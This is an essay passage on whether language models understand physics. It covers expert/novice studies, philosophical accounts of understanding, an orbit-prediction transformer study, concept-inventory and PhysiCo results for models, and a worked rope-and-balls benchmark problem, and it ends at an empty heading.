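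The undergraduates mostly grouped problems by the objects in them. All eight put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven of the eight paired two problems about blocks on slopes. The PhD students grouped problems by the law needed to solve them. Six of the eight paired two problems that looked quite different but could both be solved using conservation of energy. Both groups made between eight and nine categories on average, but of the 20 distinct categories that more than one person used, only five appeared in both groups. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds per problem compared with 30 for the undergraduates, so they weren't just spotting keywords faster.

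In a second study, Chi and colleagues wrote 20 problems in which the same objects appeared with different laws, including two problems that were identical except for the final question. One beginner sorted the problems entirely by appearance, and labelled two "Conservation of Energy" because they mentioned energy, though solving them required conservation of momentum. A fourth-year undergraduate used physical principles but kept separate groups for, say, force problems with springs and those without. A physics professor grouped all but one problem by the intended law.

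These samples were very small, and later work makes the contrast less sharp. In *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found that experts relied mainly on principles but judged less well when two problems looked alike. In *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, Mason and Singh repeated the task in three large classes and reported results that contrast with the original ones, so the original eight undergraduates may not represent beginners in general.

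Sorting still measures how people decide which principle applies, which a final answer can't show. A student may use conservation of energy because the problem resembles last week's homework, while an expert uses it because no friction is acting, but both write the same equation.

### Three accounts of understanding

On one view, the students who calculate correctly but have wrong ideas lack certain abilities. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) calls this a functional definition, under which we can infer understanding from performance on particular tasks. In physics, the main abilities are explaining a result, predicting what will happen, applying an idea to an unfamiliar situation and detecting errors. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (2026), which is about human scientists, likewise includes the ability to explain a claim's assumptions and limitations, and to challenge the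 claim and reject it if necessary.

This account is easy to turn into a test, but someone has to choose the tasks. *Do Zombies Understand?* recounts that chess served for nearly 50 years as a stand-in for machine understanding before people stopped using it that way. People can keep adding harder tasks whenever a machine succeeds, so the account needs a reason for including some tasks and leaving out others.

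The philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003) offer a more specific criterion in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed steel container will make the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure must rise. Someone with this ability would also catch GPT-4o's mistake in the PHYBench problem about three hanging balls, where its formula left out the balls' weight.

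Whether a theory meets the criterion depends on who is using it. According to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, scientists value different qualities in a theory, and their skills determine which qualities make it intelligible to them. For example, some physicists reason well with pictures and others with equations.

The theory also doesn't have to be true. In *Scientific understanding*, de Regt (2015) argues that scientists can therefore understand phenomena through simplified or even fictional models, such as a gas made of tiny hard balls. In *Towards Ideal Understanding*, however, Hubert and Malfatti count intelligibility as only one of five conditions for ideal understanding, along with others such as accurate representation and sufficient truth. The two views are compatible if a rough model gives some understanding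 and a more accurate one gives more.

A third account treats abilities as evidence of understanding, not as understanding itself. On this view, a person or machine understands a theory if it has an internal representation with the theory's structure and uses that representation to produce answers. Understanding Newtonian mechanics would mean representing quantities such as position, velocity, mass and force, and relating them as Newton's laws do. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) similarly describes human understanding as having concepts that go beyond the statistics of words, and associates it with simple models, clear causes and the ability to learn from little data.

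### Three difficult cases

The accounts of conceptual understanding agree that a physicist understands physics if they can explain, predict and calculate, and their thinking follows the theory. The accounts disagree about cases where one of these is missing.

| Case | A set of abilities | Seeing consequences without calculation | An internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student who calculates without insight | Partial understanding | No understanding of the topic | Little or none, since the equations aren't part of her picture of the situation |
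| An expert who sees the answer but slips in the algebra | Nearly full understanding | Full understanding | Full understanding |
| A system that predicts perfectly by unknown means | Partial, or full if it can also explain, transfer and detect errors | Only if it uses a theory | Unknown until someone finds out how it works |

The student could be one of those who got ten for the resistors and zero for the bulbs. By the abilities account she has some understanding, which seems fair, because solving circuit equations is a real skill. She does worse by the de Regt and Dieks criterion, which requires exactly this kind of prediction about which bulbs get brighter. The representation account is harder to apply because she seems to have two representations: a set of correct equations for exams, and a mental picture in which the battery always supplies the same current. Mazur's student, who asked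 which way to answer, apparently knew that he or she had two. To apply the representation account, we would have to know which representation a person uses for which questions.

The expert is easier to judge. Suppose a physicist sees that the tension in the middle string of the hanging balls must exceed 2mg, because the two lower balls accelerate upwards, and that the extra tension grows with the square of the speed. She then loses a factor of two and writes 2mg + 2mv₀²/l. Her answer gets no marks under accuracy scoring, but she understands the problem on all three accounts. If a colleague asked her to check the acceleration of the second ball, she would probably find the mistake, while a student who had copied the formula might not know where to look.

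The accounts disagree most about a machine that predicts perfectly. On the abilities account, predicting is one of four abilities, so a machine that could only predict the positions of planets would understand little, however accurate it was. If it also had the other three abilities, that would be enough for understanding. On De Regt's account, as Brain Inspired's *BI 225 Henk De Regt* summarises it, to understand something you must be able to produce an explanation of it based on a theory. A machine that worked only from a huge table of past positions couldn't do that.

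Physicists face some of the same difficulty. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* mentions the long-standing criticism that quantum mechanics provides an effective way to calculate but no conceptual understanding. Yet physicists can often see roughly what quantum mechanics implies without solving its equations. For instance, they know that squeezing an electron into a smaller box raises its lowest energy. By the de Regt and Dieks criterion, they understand the theory, even if they disagree about what kind of world it describes.

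Outsiders can observe abilities but can't directly observe a representation. In *AI and the FCI*, West (2023) therefore asks only whether ChatGPT can "project" an understanding of physics, and compares this to a poker player projecting confidence with or without good cards.

### A model that predicted orbits without Newton's law

Vafa, Chang and colleagues built a system that predicts very well and tested whether it had learned the theory behind its predictions (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They took the idea from the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The same law applies to falling objects and the tides.

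The team simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a *transformer*, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next positions. It had 109 million parameters, far fewer than most modern language models have. Its training data contained positions but no forces or masses. Its predictions for solar systems it hadn't seen had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means a perfect fit.

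If the model had been using something like Newton's law, a little extra training should have been enough for it to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system and trained it to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and all five were wrong. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that had access to the true masses and distances.

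A second test did not use the concept of force. The team made 100 small sets of examples. In each set, a simple rule computed a number from a system's true Newtonian state, meaning its masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A separate copy of the model learned from each set and made predictions for new orbits. A model that relied on the Newtonian state should make similar predictions for two orbits in nearly the same state. But the copies often gave different predictions for very similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

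Experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well without representing the full state. The team trained models on lists of moves, then trained them further to reconstruct the board. The reconstructed boards often had pieces of the wrong colour or in the wrong place, but their legal next moves frequently matched those on the real board. The models had apparently kept enough information to predict legal moves and lost some of the rest. Models that did better on the team's state test also learned new tasks about the board more successfully.

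### Objections and a reply

One objection is that the orbits may not have contained the information needed for the force test. A light planet's path around a heavy star doesn't depend on the planet's mass, but the force on it does, so no one could work out that mass from the positions alone. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two known force values from each test system in the extra training. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. That model did no better, and the formula search gave a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, so the missing masses can't be the whole explanation.

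Another objection is that the test needs a theory to compare the model with. A failure shows that the model didn't extrapolate in Newtonian terms, but doesn't show what it did instead. Vafa and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that the model used separate rules of thumb for different tasks.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the original model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so at the start of training, neighbouring intervals were no more closely related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four blurry clumps. Without accurate distances, a model can't calculate a force that depends on distance.

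They trained new models on ordinary numerical coordinates and added small random errors to the past positions, which taught the models to recover from their own mistakes. Then they varied how many past positions a model could use. To see what the models represented, they looked for quantities that a linear formula could compute from the models' internal activity.

| Past positions available | Fit for force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the ellipse (R²) |
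|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

With only two past positions as input, the model represented force very accurately. With 100, it seems to have fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, and continued along it. So the same kind of network can learn either description, depending on how many past positions it is given.

The result for force is less surprising than it looks. For a short time step Δt, the next position is roughly 2r₂ − r₁ + a(Δt)², where r₁ and r₂ are the last two positions and a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. A model that has only r₁ and r₂ must therefore work out a to predict accurately. Liu and colleagues also gave every star the same gravitational strength, so the model never had to infer a star's mass. Even if researchers can read force from a network's activity, the network may not use it, which is why Vafa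 and colleagues preferred to test how a model learns new tasks.

The model with 100 positions also predicted more accurately over long periods, because fitting an ellipse to many points reduces the effect of errors in any one of them. Someone choosing between the two models by prediction score would therefore pick the one with the narrower theory. If a second star came close, the planet would no longer follow an ellipse, but Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues speculate that a model based on forces would work better in such situations.

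The two models raise a problem for the representation account because it is unclear which theory a system has to represent. Kepler's ellipses are real physics, and astronomers used them successfully before Newton's theory of gravity. It seems reasonable to say that the model with 100 positions understood the shape of orbits but not their cause. A language model differs from both because its training text states Newton's law many times. It can quote the law, but whether it relies on the law when it solves a problem is an open question.

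### Testing people and machines in the same way

Several researchers, including De Regt, want tests of understanding that would work for both people and machines. He published *Towards a benchmark for scientific understanding in humans and machines* with Barman, Caron and Claassen in 2024. *Technological Understanding* (2025) cites that paper.

*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) adapts the de Regt and Dieks criterion to machines. By its standard, a machine has gained scientific understanding if it can recognise a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context. The requirement of a new context rules out a machine that has only stored a list of well-known consequences.

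The first part is hard to test on a machine. Mazur gave his students only about a minute for each conceptual question, because with more time they could fall back on equations. A language model can write out a full calculation in seconds, so a time limit won't stop it. Even if asked to answer immediately, without written working, the model might still calculate internally. It would be better to ask questions that a routine calculation can't settle, such as which of several changes to an experiment would matter most when the exact values are unknown.

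The same question can also measure different things in people and machines. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* describes how BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments by using statistical clues in the wording. People taking the test wouldn't normally notice these clues, so a fair comparison needs checks for shortcuts that only machines are likely to find.

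*On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* also proposes that a machine has understanding if it can teach that understanding to a human expert. Scientists already judge a colleague's understanding partly by whether the colleague's explanation lets them see the point for themselves. To test a machine this way, one group of physicists could learn an unfamiliar result from the machine and another group could learn it from the person who discovered it. Examiners who didn't know which group was which could then ask both groups to apply the result to new cases.

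A good textbook might pass such a test, though nobody thinks a book understands physics. To exclude textbooks, the test would have to let learners ask questions that the teacher couldn't have prepared for. A machine that failed might still understand the result, as many good physicists who teach poorly do, because the condition is meant to be sufficient, not necessary.

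## Student concept tests given to language models

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test that shows teachers which ideas their students hold. The best known is the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), which has 30 questions on forces and motion. Teachers try to keep its questions off the internet, but this original question works the same way:

A player pushes a curling stone across the ice and lets go. Two seconds later, the stone is still gliding in a straight line. Ignoring friction and air resistance, which horizontal forces act on the stone now?

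- A. None.
- B. A constant forward force from the push.
- C. A forward force from the push that is gradually fading.
- D. A backward force, because moving things naturally come to rest.

The answer is A. The player stopped pushing the object when they let go, and an object with no force on it keeps moving at a constant speed. Students who choose B or C believe that it takes a force to sustain motion. Those who choose C also think that the push gets used up, an idea that physics teachers call *impetus*. A student who chooses D thinks that rest is the natural state of things. Each wrong choice points to a particular misconception, and a student who makes the same kind of choice on several questions probably holds that misconception.

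Test developers usually find these misconceptions by interviewing students and asking open questions, then turn common wrong answers into options and try the test on several hundred people (Kieser, Wulff and colleagues, 2023, *Educational data augmentation in physics education research using ChatGPT*). The misconceptions often persist after teaching. When West gave the FCI to 415 students at the end of a university mechanics course, 38% thought that a ball thrown upwards still had an upward force on it after leaving the hand.

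### From ChatGPT to GPT-4o

In January 2023, Kortemeyer gave ChatGPT the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), describing the figures in words because the model could only read text (*Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, 2023). ChatGPT answered 18 of the 30 questions correctly, or 60%, which physics teachers treat as the threshold for beginning to think in Newtonian terms.

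Many of ChatGPT's mistakes resembled those students make. In several answers, a moving object that received a sideways push immediately moved in the direction of the push, regardless of its earlier motion. In another, the object returned to its original motion once the force stopped. ChatGPT also assumed more than once that the more active of two objects exerts the greater force. Kortemeyer suspected that it had memorised the test, so he changed the setting of one question and the order of its options. ChatGPT still chose the right answer, but one question is too few to establish whether it had memorised the test.

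West got a similar result a few weeks later with 23 FCI questions that could be put into words. ChatGPT answered 15 correctly, but only 10 of its explanations had no errors that a physicist wouldn't make. In March 2023, the newly released GPT-4 got 22 right, and 20 of its explanations were fully correct. It missed only a question about pushing a box, and its answer would have been right if air resistance mattered. When West added that air resistance was negligible, GPT-4 answered correctly.

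By 2025, models could read images, so researchers could give them the tests as students see them. Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested GPT-4o on screenshots of 54 inventories, 53 available in English. It averaged 71% in English. In every subject category except laboratory skills, it scored higher than the average student does after taking a course.

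Scores varied widely around the average. GPT-4o scored 85% in thermodynamics but 35% in laboratory skills, such as judging the uncertainty of a measurement. It scored 32% on a test about graphs of quantum wave functions and about 26% on one about light rays, mirrors and lenses. The laboratory result is less certain than the others because it comes from only two tests, and the team didn't count the partial credit that one of them gives for some wrong answers.

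### What reasoning models improved

Models trained to write out long reasoning before answering did much better on some of these tests. In mid-2025, Polverini and Gregorcic gave 15 models 102 questions from four inventories (*Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, 2025). Almost all the questions depend on a picture, and each model attempted every question ten times.

| Subject of the test | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
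|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and magnetism | 57.1% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Graphs of motion | 50.4% | 88.5% | 84.2% |
| Quantum graphs | 22.4% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Mirrors, lenses and light rays | 36.5% | 45.5% | 51.5% |
| All 102 questions | 42.8% | 76.2% | 75.8% |

The biggest gain was on quantum graphs, where GPT-4o had scored close to chance. The test on light rays remained difficult, and extended reasoning may have helped little, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.5% with its reasoning mode on and 38.5% with it off. Models have continued to improve on graphs of motion. Stone, Zhang and Utter (2026), in *AI is ready, but are the students?*, found GPT-5 markedly more accurate than GPT-4 had been on the same test.

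Longer reasoning can also change which physical assumptions a model makes. Dunlap, Parent and Widenhorn (2026), in *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals*, asked how fast a basketball is moving at the bottom of a ramp one metre high. The options were 4.4 metres per second for a ball sliding without friction, 3.7 for a rolling solid ball, and 3.4 for a rolling hollow ball, the most realistic assumption. GPT-5 chose the hollow ball in one of 40 attempts at its lowest reasoning setting and in every attempt at the medium and high settings.

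The team also gave the models an invented chat history in which the model had argued for one option and the user had replied with an argument for another. With this history, GPT-5 at its lowest effort setting chose the hollow ball 72% of the time. Without it, GPT-5 had usually treated the ball as rolling but solid. The low-effort failures did not come from a lack of knowledge, since the model could work with a hollow ball but rarely proposed one unprompted.

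### A test that models could not have seen

The FCI dates from 1992, and the other established inventories have also been in use for years, so models may have been trained on their questions. In *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using a new 21-question test on relative motion that had never appeared online. They ran three models 30 times on each question in the winter of 2025–26. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89% and GPT-5.2 73%, compared with 62% for 267 first-year physics students. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, and its score rose to about 86% with the mode on.

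Leaked questions can't explain these scores. The physics is standard textbook material, so the models may still have relied on similar problems, but they had to apply what they knew to new situations and drawings.

The team also read all 1,890 replies and judged separately whether the model had described the picture correctly, whether its physics was right, and whether its final choice followed from its reasoning. Most failures began with a misreading of the picture. In one question, Alice travels along a river in a boat and Roberto watches from a bridge while a drone flies straight across to the opposite bank. The task is to decide whether the drone's speed is greater for Alice than for Roberto.

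If the boat's speed is u and the drone's speed is w, Alice sees the drone move backwards along the river at u and across it at w. Its speed relative to her is therefore √(u² + w²), which is always greater than w. About 84% of students got the question right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong in all 30 attempts, each time answering that the speeds had to be known.

GPT-5.2 applied the right physics but misread the drawing, taking the drone's path to slant along the river. For such a path, its answer that the result depends on the speeds would have been correct. If the drone also moves downstream at speed c, its speed is √(c² + w²) for Roberto and √((c − u)² + w²) for Alice. Alice's value is smaller if c is more than half of u and larger if c is less than half of u. Turning on the model's reasoning mode hardly helped.

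Longer reasoning reduced errors in physics much more. In a question about a pendulum in free fall, GPT-5.2's answers sometimes didn't account for the rigid rod, which would still keep the weight moving in a circle. Turning reasoning on raised its accuracy on this question from 60% to 100%, compared with 31% for students.

The models' most persistent weakness was on questions with perspective drawings. One question shows a container of water sliding down a rough slope and asks how the water surface tilts. Gemini 3 Flash got it right 57% of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 33% and GPT-5.2 3%. GPT-5.2 chose the correct answer only once. It argued that the surface tilted more steeply than the slope, which is physically impossible, then misread the options and happened to pick the right letter.

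These failures matter for physics even if they begin with vision, because physicists constantly reason from diagrams. But they don't show that a model has the wrong idea of relative motion. Giving the same question in words would help to show whether the model misread the diagram or misunderstood the physics. In 2023, West did this with a question about a ball moving in a circle on a string that breaks, using compass directions instead of a drawing, and GPT-4 answered correctly. Dunlap and colleagues gave newer models an altered version with a drawing. The models stated the right rule, that the ball flies off along the tangent, but many then chose the wrong arrow.

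### Why a high score means less for a model

Physics teachers have written about these misconceptions for decades, so even a model that never saw the test questions may have learned from their articles which answers are correct and which wrong ones students tend to choose. When Kieser and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer the FCI as a student with a particular misconception would, its choices changed in ways that partly resembled real students' answers. A model's wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that it has a misconception, because the model may be repeating something people often write.

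A more basic problem is that the wrong options are written to catch mistakes people make. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize the argument in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as correct or incorrect, and write f* for the right interpretation. People's interpretations form a limited set, F_h. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions for which f* is the only interpretation in F_h that gives all the right answers. A person who answers them all correctly must therefore understand the concept.

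If people held only the four ideas behind the options in the curling question, that question alone would show who had the right idea, because only they would choose A. But a model might have a fifth idea, that objects need no force to keep moving on ice but do need one in space. It would then choose A and still be wrong about spacecraft. Hardly anyone thinks this way, so the test works for people, but it works for models only if they have no misunderstandings that people lack.

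The new relative-motion test suggests that models' errors often differ from students'. GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, got five of the 21 questions wrong more than half the time, and on all five its most common wrong choice differed from the students'. Donaldson and colleagues describe another error that probably has a non-human cause. Early models kept using the standard form of an equation from special relativity where the question needed its inverse, probably because the standard form is far more common in textbooks.

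An inventory can also measure different things in students and language models. The river question tests students' ideas about relative motion, but it mainly tested GPT-5.2's ability to read a drawing. The language of the test can have a similar effect. Kortemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 74% on the FCI in Polish and 20% in Punjabi, no better than guessing among five options. Some translations may be poor, but the gap does not reflect a difference in GPT-4o's understanding of forces.

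The scores still have some value. A model's unusual misunderstanding should eventually show up in its explanations or its answers to unfamiliar questions. Tufino and colleagues checked both and found almost no physics errors in 630 replies from Gemini 3 Flash. That is better evidence of understanding than the model's 97% score alone, at least for relative motion.

### Correct definitions and wrong applications

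When a model passes a keystone but doesn't have the concept, Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the sham villages of Russian legend. In their main example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked, it recognised that the word didn't rhyme.

To measure how often this happens, the team tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, none of them from physics. The keystone was a correct definition, which the models gave 94.2% of the time. The models then had to apply the concept by classifying examples, writing new ones and editing existing ones. The "potemkin rate", based on how often a model failed after giving a correct definition, was 0.55 for classification and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks.

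The figure of 0.55 means that the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. Guessing on the yes-or-no classification questions would be wrong half the time, so the team doubled the error rate to make 1 correspond to guessing.

A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper*, objects that this doubling makes the results look worse than they are. The post halves all three rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%. But Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled the rate only for tasks with a 50% chance of guessing correctly, and their table mentions only classification. The 40% failure rates for writing and editing therefore seem not to have been doubled.

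The post's other objections are harder to answer. One is that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, so defining a concept is a poor test of understanding even for people. The other is that the study has no human scores on the same tasks. The team gives examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept supposedly wouldn't make, but these examples don't show how often people fail. The post's author still thinks people would fail less than 20% to 30% of the time and accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly.

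When the team counted a concept as understood only if the model had correctly defined it and classified several examples, the model's performance on further examples improved only modestly.

A second experiment tested whether models' judgments matched their own answers. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept, then judged in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. But reasoning models weren't consistently better at applying concepts. DeepSeek-R1 was slightly better than the similar DeepSeek-V3 at classification but worse at editing, where it failed 52% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 failed 36% of the time.

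A model can state a rule and still fail to use it for several reasons. The models that stated the tangent rule for the ball on a string and then chose the wrong arrow would count as potemkins by this method, even though they misread the picture. The potemkin rate therefore measures how unreliable it is to infer one ability from the other, but a failure does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the concept.

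### Physical concepts drawn on grids

*The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) applies a similar comparison to physics. Its test, PhysiCo, covers 52 concepts from school physics, such as gravity, inertia and buoyancy. In the verbal part, models read a Wikipedia definition with the concept's name removed and chose the concept from four options. GPT-3.5 scored 97% and GPT-4 95%. Human judges also found no factual errors in the descriptions of the concepts that either model wrote.

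The other part uses small grids of coloured squares, in pairs that show a situation before and after a change. For gravity, a coloured shape might be near the top of the first grid and at the bottom of the second. The solver sees three such pairs and chooses the concept they illustrate from four options. Annotators drew one set of grids for the test. For a second, more subjective set, they picked abstract puzzles from ARC that reminded them of a physical concept.

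| Solver | Specially drawn grids | Grids from ARC puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| GPT-4, grids as numbers | 28.2% | 38.3% |
| GPT-4o, grids as images | 45.2% | 36.5% |
| o1, grids as images | 42.5% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, grids as images | 43.2% | 36.8% |
| o3-mini, grids as numbers | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, grids as numbers | 29.5% | 55.0% |
| People | 89.5% | 77.8% |

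The best model was 43 points behind people on the specially drawn grids and 23 points behind on the ARC puzzles. The study concludes that the models can repeat facts about physical concepts without deeply understanding them.

To check whether the grids test perception instead of physics, the team asked GPT-4o to describe the objects in 60 pairs of grids and say what had changed. It was right 86.7% of the time, far above its score on the concepts. Giving GPT-4 worked examples didn't improve its results, and neither did training two smaller models on grid data.

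This answers only part of the objection. Each question has three pairs, and if a model reads each one correctly 86.7% of the time, independently of the others, it will read all three correctly only about 65% of the time. Misreading one pair wouldn't always lead to a wrong answer, but perception errors could still explain a good share of the failures. GPT-4o's score of 45% is low enough that they probably don't explain all of its failures.

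Models may do badly on PhysiCo's grid questions because they are weak at abstract analogy rather than physics. They have to notice, for example, that moving squares could stand for falling objects. DeepSeek-R1's uneven results suggest that its method mattered too. It tried to find an exact rule that turned the first grid into the second, which suits ARC puzzles but not the looser drawings made for PhysiCo. A fairer test would compare these grids with equally abstract ones about non-physical ideas, such as sorting or copying. If models did just as badly on those, their low PhysiCo scores would be weak evidence of a poor grasp of physics.

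The newest models in the study date from early 2025. Current ones may do much better on PhysiCo, as newer models did on ARC.

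## Solving a problem as mathematics and reasoning about it physically

Concept tests involve little calculation, but most benchmark problems involve a lot of it. Language models are very good at algebra, so they might score highly on these problems mainly through mathematical skill, while understanding little of the physics. How well they can do with algebra alone depends on how much of the physics the question leaves to the solver.

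### The stages of solving a problem

A physicist who starts from a real situation has to do roughly six things, and an exam question does some of them in advance.

| Stage | Who does it in a typical exam question |
|---|---|
| Choose a question worth answering | The author, who names the quantity to find |
| Idealise the situation by deciding what to neglect | Mostly the author, with words such as "smooth" and "identical" |
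| Pick the principles that apply | The solver, often with hints from the wording |
| Write equations | The solver |
| Solve the equations | The solver |
| Interpret the result and check that it makes sense | The solver, but usually for no marks |

Education researchers divide the work in similar ways. Redish and Kuo (2014), in *Language of physics, language of math*, describe a cycle of modelling a system, processing the mathematics, interpreting the result and evaluating whether the model was good enough. They add that real work is less orderly because the physics and the mathematics are intertwined. *Analytic Framework for Students' Use of Mathematics in Upper-Division Physics* (2013) finds considerable agreement among researchers on the general structure of expert problem solving. It also describes Docktor's marking scheme, which scores students on five processes, only one of which is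 mathematical procedure. The stages cover only work on paper. Smidt (2026) points out that in experimental physics, what people can build also limits which questions they can ask.

PHYBench's rules spell out the problem writer's share of the work. Qiu and colleagues required every problem to name a target quantity, define all its variables and have a single correct solution that needs no unstated assumptions. These rules make grading possible, but they also remove most of the second stage. Redish and Kuo make the same complaint about physics courses, which give students ready-made models, leave them to do the algebra, rarely ask them to interpret the result and even more rarely ask whether the model was adequate. They write that "success is not evidence of problem-solving expertise" when teachers then simplify the problems further.

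Skipping the judgement in these stages can produce nonsense even when each step looks right. *Blending physical knowledge with mathematical form in physics problem solving* (Eichenlaub and Redish, 2018) describes a textbook that tells students to simplify, draw, solve and check. One exercise asks what volume the water from a person's sweat occupies after it evaporates. The solution manual follows all four steps and treats the vapour as a separate body of gas, which turns half a litre of sweat into roughly 700 litres of vapour. But the vapour mixes with the air and spreads through the whole room, so the calculated volume doesn't describe anything. A benchmark that used this solution as its reference answer would reward a model for the calculation and penalise one that objected to it.

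### The rope problem, step by step

The PHYBench rope problem, in which the grading program rejected a correct answer, shows how much physics an idealised question can still contain. Three identical balls touch one another on a smooth table, and a fourth rests on top of them. Each ball weighs P. A rope with tension T holds the bottom three together at the height of their centres.

Let each ball have radius r. Every centre is 2r from the other three, so the four centres form a regular tetrahedron. The top centre is directly above the middle of the triangle formed by the three lower centres, at a horizontal distance of 2r/√3 from each of them. The line from the top centre to any lower centre therefore makes an angle θ with the vertical, where sin θ = 1/√3 and cos θ = √(2/3).

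Each of the three lower balls pushes on the top ball with a force N along such a line. The upward components of these forces must add up to the top ball's weight P, so 3N cos θ = P, which gives N = P/√6.

The top ball pushes back on each lower ball just as hard, downwards and outwards. The horizontal part of this push is N sin θ = P/(3√2). The table supports the downward part, but it is smooth, so only the rope can stop the ball from sliding outwards.

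The rope leaves each ball in two straight stretches with an angle of 60° between them. Each stretch pulls with force T, so together they pull the ball inwards with a force of 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting √3 T equal to P/(3√2) gives T = P/(3√6), or about 0.14P.

| Step | Kind |
|---|---|
| Treat the balls as rigid and at rest | Physical, mostly done by the author |
| See that the three contact forces are equal and point along the lines between centres | Physical |
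| Find sin θ and cos θ from the tetrahedron | Mathematical |
| Balance the vertical forces on the top ball | Physical |
| Solve for N and find its horizontal part | Mathematical |
| Apply the opposite force to each lower ball, and assume that the lower balls don't push on one another | Physical |
| See that the rope pulls each ball from two sides | Physical |
| Add the two pulls to get √3 T | Mathematical |
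| Balance the horizontal forces on a lower ball | Physical |
| Solve for T | Mathematical |

None of the physical steps is difficult, but a mistake in any of them makes the answer wrong even if the algebra is perfect. A solver who forgets that the rope pulls from two sides will write T = P/(3√2), which is too large by a factor of √3.

A physicist might then check the result by changing the top ball's size but not its weight. A huge ball would press almost straight down on the other three, so the rope should hardly be needed. A small one would sit deep in the gap and force the others apart like a wedge. For a top ball of radius R, the same derivation gives T = P tan θ/(3√3), with sin θ = 2r/(√3(R + r)). As expected, the tension falls towards zero for a very large ball and grows without limit as R shrinks towards 0.155r, the size at which the ball would drop through the gap. PHYBench doesn't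 score this check, although it is good evidence that a solver can picture the situation.

### What the question leaves unsaid

The derivation assumes that the lower balls don't push on one another. Suppose that each pair does, with a force C. Every lower ball then gets an extra outward push of √3 C from its two neighbours, and the balance of forces becomes

√3 T = P/(3√2) + √3 C, so T = P/(3√6) + C.

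The reference answer is therefore the smallest possible tension, and it is correct only if C is zero. That is a reasonable assumption if the rope was snug but not under tension before the fourth ball was added. The top ball then pushes the others outward, so they stop pressing on one another.

If someone had pulled the rope tight first, to a tension T₀, the balls would already have been pressing together with C = T₀. The laws of force balance can't say what happens next, because they give one equation for two unknowns. The answer depends on the materials:

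- If the rope stretches much more easily than the balls compress, its tension hardly changes when the fourth ball is added, as long as T₀ was more than P/(3√6). The lower balls simply press on one another less.
- If the rope barely stretches and the balls are softer, C stays close to T₀ and the tension rises to about T₀ + P/(3√6).

The question also specifies that the table is smooth, but not whether the balls are. Friction between the top ball and a lower one would start the lower ball turning, and nothing else in this symmetrical arrangement could stop it. The friction must therefore be zero while the balls are at rest, so the answer is the same for rough and smooth balls. If the table were rough too, friction from the table could balance friction from the top ball, and the pile would stand without a rope if the surfaces were rough enough.

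The question should have ruled out initial tension under Qiu and colleagues' own rule. The audit's reviewers still considered it sound, presumably because physicists know how such exercises are meant to be read. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the intended answer, but Ansari and colleagues print only its final formula, which doesn't show whether the model noticed the assumption of no initial tension. It could have reasoned about the rope or followed the usual pattern of textbook problems. A reply that called P/(3√6) the minimum tension would be better evidence of physical reasoning, but a strict grader might mark it wrong.

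### The questions GPT-5.6 Sol kept missing

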